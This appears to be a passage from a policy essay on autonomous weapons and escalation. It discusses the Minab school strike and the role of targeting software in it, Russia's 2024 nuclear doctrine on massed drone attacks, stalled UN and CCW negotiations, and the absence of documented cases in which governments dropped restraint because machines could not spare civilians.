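
At about 11:22 on the first morning of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed 156 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), but by 2016 a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and by 2018 the school's walls were pink and blue.

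The missile was precise and, as far as is known, went where people had sent it. The New York Times reported that the school was probably on the target list because of outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN later reported that users had ignored a warning in military software that the information was old. Planners were using Maven, a system that combines surveillance data and helps compile targets quickly, and officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. Whether software proposed the school as a target is not public. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had acted recklessly.

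Minab was therefore a failure of discrimination without an autonomous weapon. It matters here because software helped to compile the targets.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the deaths murder within hours and promised they would not go unanswered. Ali Bahreini, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, argued that the deaths could not be collateral damage because a missile built for precision had struck a school full of children. These reactions are what one would expect if a reputation for accuracy makes accidents look deliberate.

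The American government did little to offer another explanation. On 7 March Trump said that Iran had done it, with munitions that had "no accuracy whatsoever". He later conceded that mistakes happen and said that nobody had done it on purpose. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation or formally accepted responsibility. The case therefore did not really test whether an honest admission of error can give both sides a way out. By contrast, the United States apologised and paid compensation after its bombers hit Schaffhausen in 1944.

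Iran did not need the missile strike on the school in Minab to justify its attacks on the Gulf. It first struck the Emirates at about 12:53 p.m. local time, an hour after the missile hit and more than an hour before Iranian news outlets began to report the school strike. Iranian officials had also warned long beforehand that Iran would attack American bases in the region.

Later in the war Iran presented some attacks as responses to particular strikes, but the targets it named were military. In June it attacked American bases in Bahrain, Jordan and Kuwait after strikes in Hormozgan, the province that includes Minab. Press TV's *June 10* (2026) presents this as the reply to attacks on water reservoirs. Press TV's *Decisive response* (2026) describes missile and drone strikes on eight American installations later that month as a reprisal for renewed attacks. After an air strike on a wedding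 in Sirik, also in Hormozgan, the IRGC fired ballistic missiles at an American air base in Jordan. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a strong incentive to make these reprisals sound lawful. The Gulf governments' lists of damage show that many Iranian weapons landed elsewhere.

Iranian officials do not appear to have cited Minab as a reason for attacking civilians. But in November, nearly nine months after the strike, the country's military chief was still promising revenge, according to Press TV's *‘Unjustifiable crime’: Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab schoolchildren’s blood* (2026). Nobody outside Tehran could tell whether this was rhetoric or a sign that the grievance might affect some later decision.

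### Drones in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Russia is the only government that has included drones in its official conditions for using nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2024, Putin approved a new version of Russia's document on nuclear deterrence. One of the circumstances it says make nuclear use possible is reliable information about a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that then cross Russia's border. Its examples are strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic vehicles. The 2020 version mentioned only the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies.

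The new document also lowered the threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The 2020 version required the attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear country with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack, which plainly describes Ukraine and its allies.

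Most Western analysts saw the changes mainly as a message to those allies. Putin had announced them in September 2024, while the United States and Britain were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their missiles deep into Russia. Heather Williams of CSIS was among those who saw them as an attempt to influence that debate. The document appeared two days after news that the United States had given permission, and on the day Ukraine first used American ATACMS missiles against Russia proper. The US government said it was not surprised and saw no reason to change its nuclear posture.

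The clause can also be read more literally, as permission for Russian leaders to act before they know what a large wave of drones is for. Such a wave could be the start of a massed air and missile attack, or could exhaust the air defences ahead of one. Russian military writers have worried for decades that an attack like that would destroy their nuclear forces or command posts before they could respond.

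The document gives no number for "massive", and its conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. Ukraine has since tested this threshold many times. Russia reported shooting down 337 drones in one night on 11 March 2025 and 604 in a wave in October 2026. Each wave was a large launch of unmanned aircraft across the border, and Russia answered with conventional weapons. In effect, Ukraine has passed the threshold through increases that were each too small to provoke a nuclear response.

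On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases thousands of kilometres from the front with 117 small drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. American officials estimated the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The service said some drones had switched to onboard software when they lost their radio links. Haas had feared an attack of roughly this kind, in which conventional weapons damage a rival's nuclear forces. Putin told Trump he would have to respond, and five days after the raid Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had destroyed only a small part of an arsenal that also includes submarines and land-based missiles, which may be why Moscow could treat the raid as an outrage rather than a disarming strike.

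The clause applies whether or not drones can spare civilians, because it takes effect when aircraft cross the border, before they have hit anybody. Writers on crisis stability worry about the same danger, that a government will have to guess the purpose of an attack while it is still in the air. Drones that are better at distinguishing civilians would reduce this danger only if the enemy could tell from radar that they had that ability.

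### What governments say at the UN

Governments at the UN do link autonomous weapons to escalation, but mostly for reasons other than the one in the five-link claim. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution expressed concern about an arms race, about "lowering the threshold for conflict" and about the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Russia and India voted against it.

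Pakistan, which has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, has argued more than most governments that they threaten stability. In September 2025 its defence minister told the Security Council that the conflict with India had been the first in which one nuclear power used autonomous munitions against another. He warned that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. He had an obvious interest in portraying India as reckless, and Pakistan has drones of its own. His argument was about speed, and governments at the UN have rarely, if ever, argued that when a weapon kills civilians by mistake, the other side has nothing to gain by holding back.

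Russia and the United States, by contrast, have long argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so reduce harm to civilians, and that existing law is enough. The American standard is that people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, while France holds that a person must remain in the decision loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

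States confronted these disagreements in Geneva in November 2026, at the five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and in practice each has a veto. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.

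*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on Monday, the first day. By Thursday evening all the operative wording was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and finally just "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for states to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the draft no longer included prohibitions, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

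The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force remain undecided. Because decisions require consensus, either Russia or the United States can stop the instrument from becoming binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the conference's outcome to opposition from those two countries.

Supporters of a treaty may now negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty. A similar ban might discourage some buyers, but it would not bind the armies whose drones matter most to this question.

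A binding agreement could have helped with assurance in particular, because a government that accepts limits on where and for how long its weapons may search for targets gives its enemy something to check. Even the experts' draft that went to Geneva had a gap. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, it covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link, only the decisions people made before launch still apply.

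### Looking for a restraint that a machine broke

Nobody has documented a government that dropped a restraint because it thought a machine could not spare its civilians. The closest cases are Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Putin said in 2024 that Ukrainian drones had ended his restraint over power plants, but he was complaining about accurate drones. Saudi Arabia dropped its restraint after finding that it gave no protection, but Iran had deliberately targeted Saudi territory. Iran has sworn to avenge a school that an American missile hit because of bad information, but it was attacking the Gulf states before it could have known much about the school.

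One reason for the lack of cases is that governments rarely say the enemy's weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers when they can accuse the enemy of targeting civilians deliberately. Ukraine, Pakistan, India, Iran and Russia all made that accusation. It wins more sympathy abroad than a complaint about guidance systems, and it doesn't give the other side an excuse. So a government that had calculated that restraint gained it nothing might well say the same things in public as one with a grievance.

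Private records might show the difference, since Churchill raised the use of gas in a private minute but not in his speech to Parliament the same day. Historians may eventually read what Saudi ministers said in March 2026 before they approved the raids. If the minutes show them discussing drones that missed American bases and hit Saudi homes, the case would fit the claim much better than it does now.

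The lack of cases is still some evidence. Ukraine has been under attack since 2022 from thousands of drones that cannot see what they are hitting, and it has had long-range drones of its own for nearly three years. If such weapons reliably destroyed the incentive to hold back, one would expect to see that in Ukraine. Its leaders have kept aiming mainly at refineries, air bases and factories, and have offered to stop hitting refineries if Russia stops hitting power stations. They have other reasons for this, above all that they depend on allies who would object to attacks on Russian homes. Those reasons might not restrain a government that does not depend on such allies.
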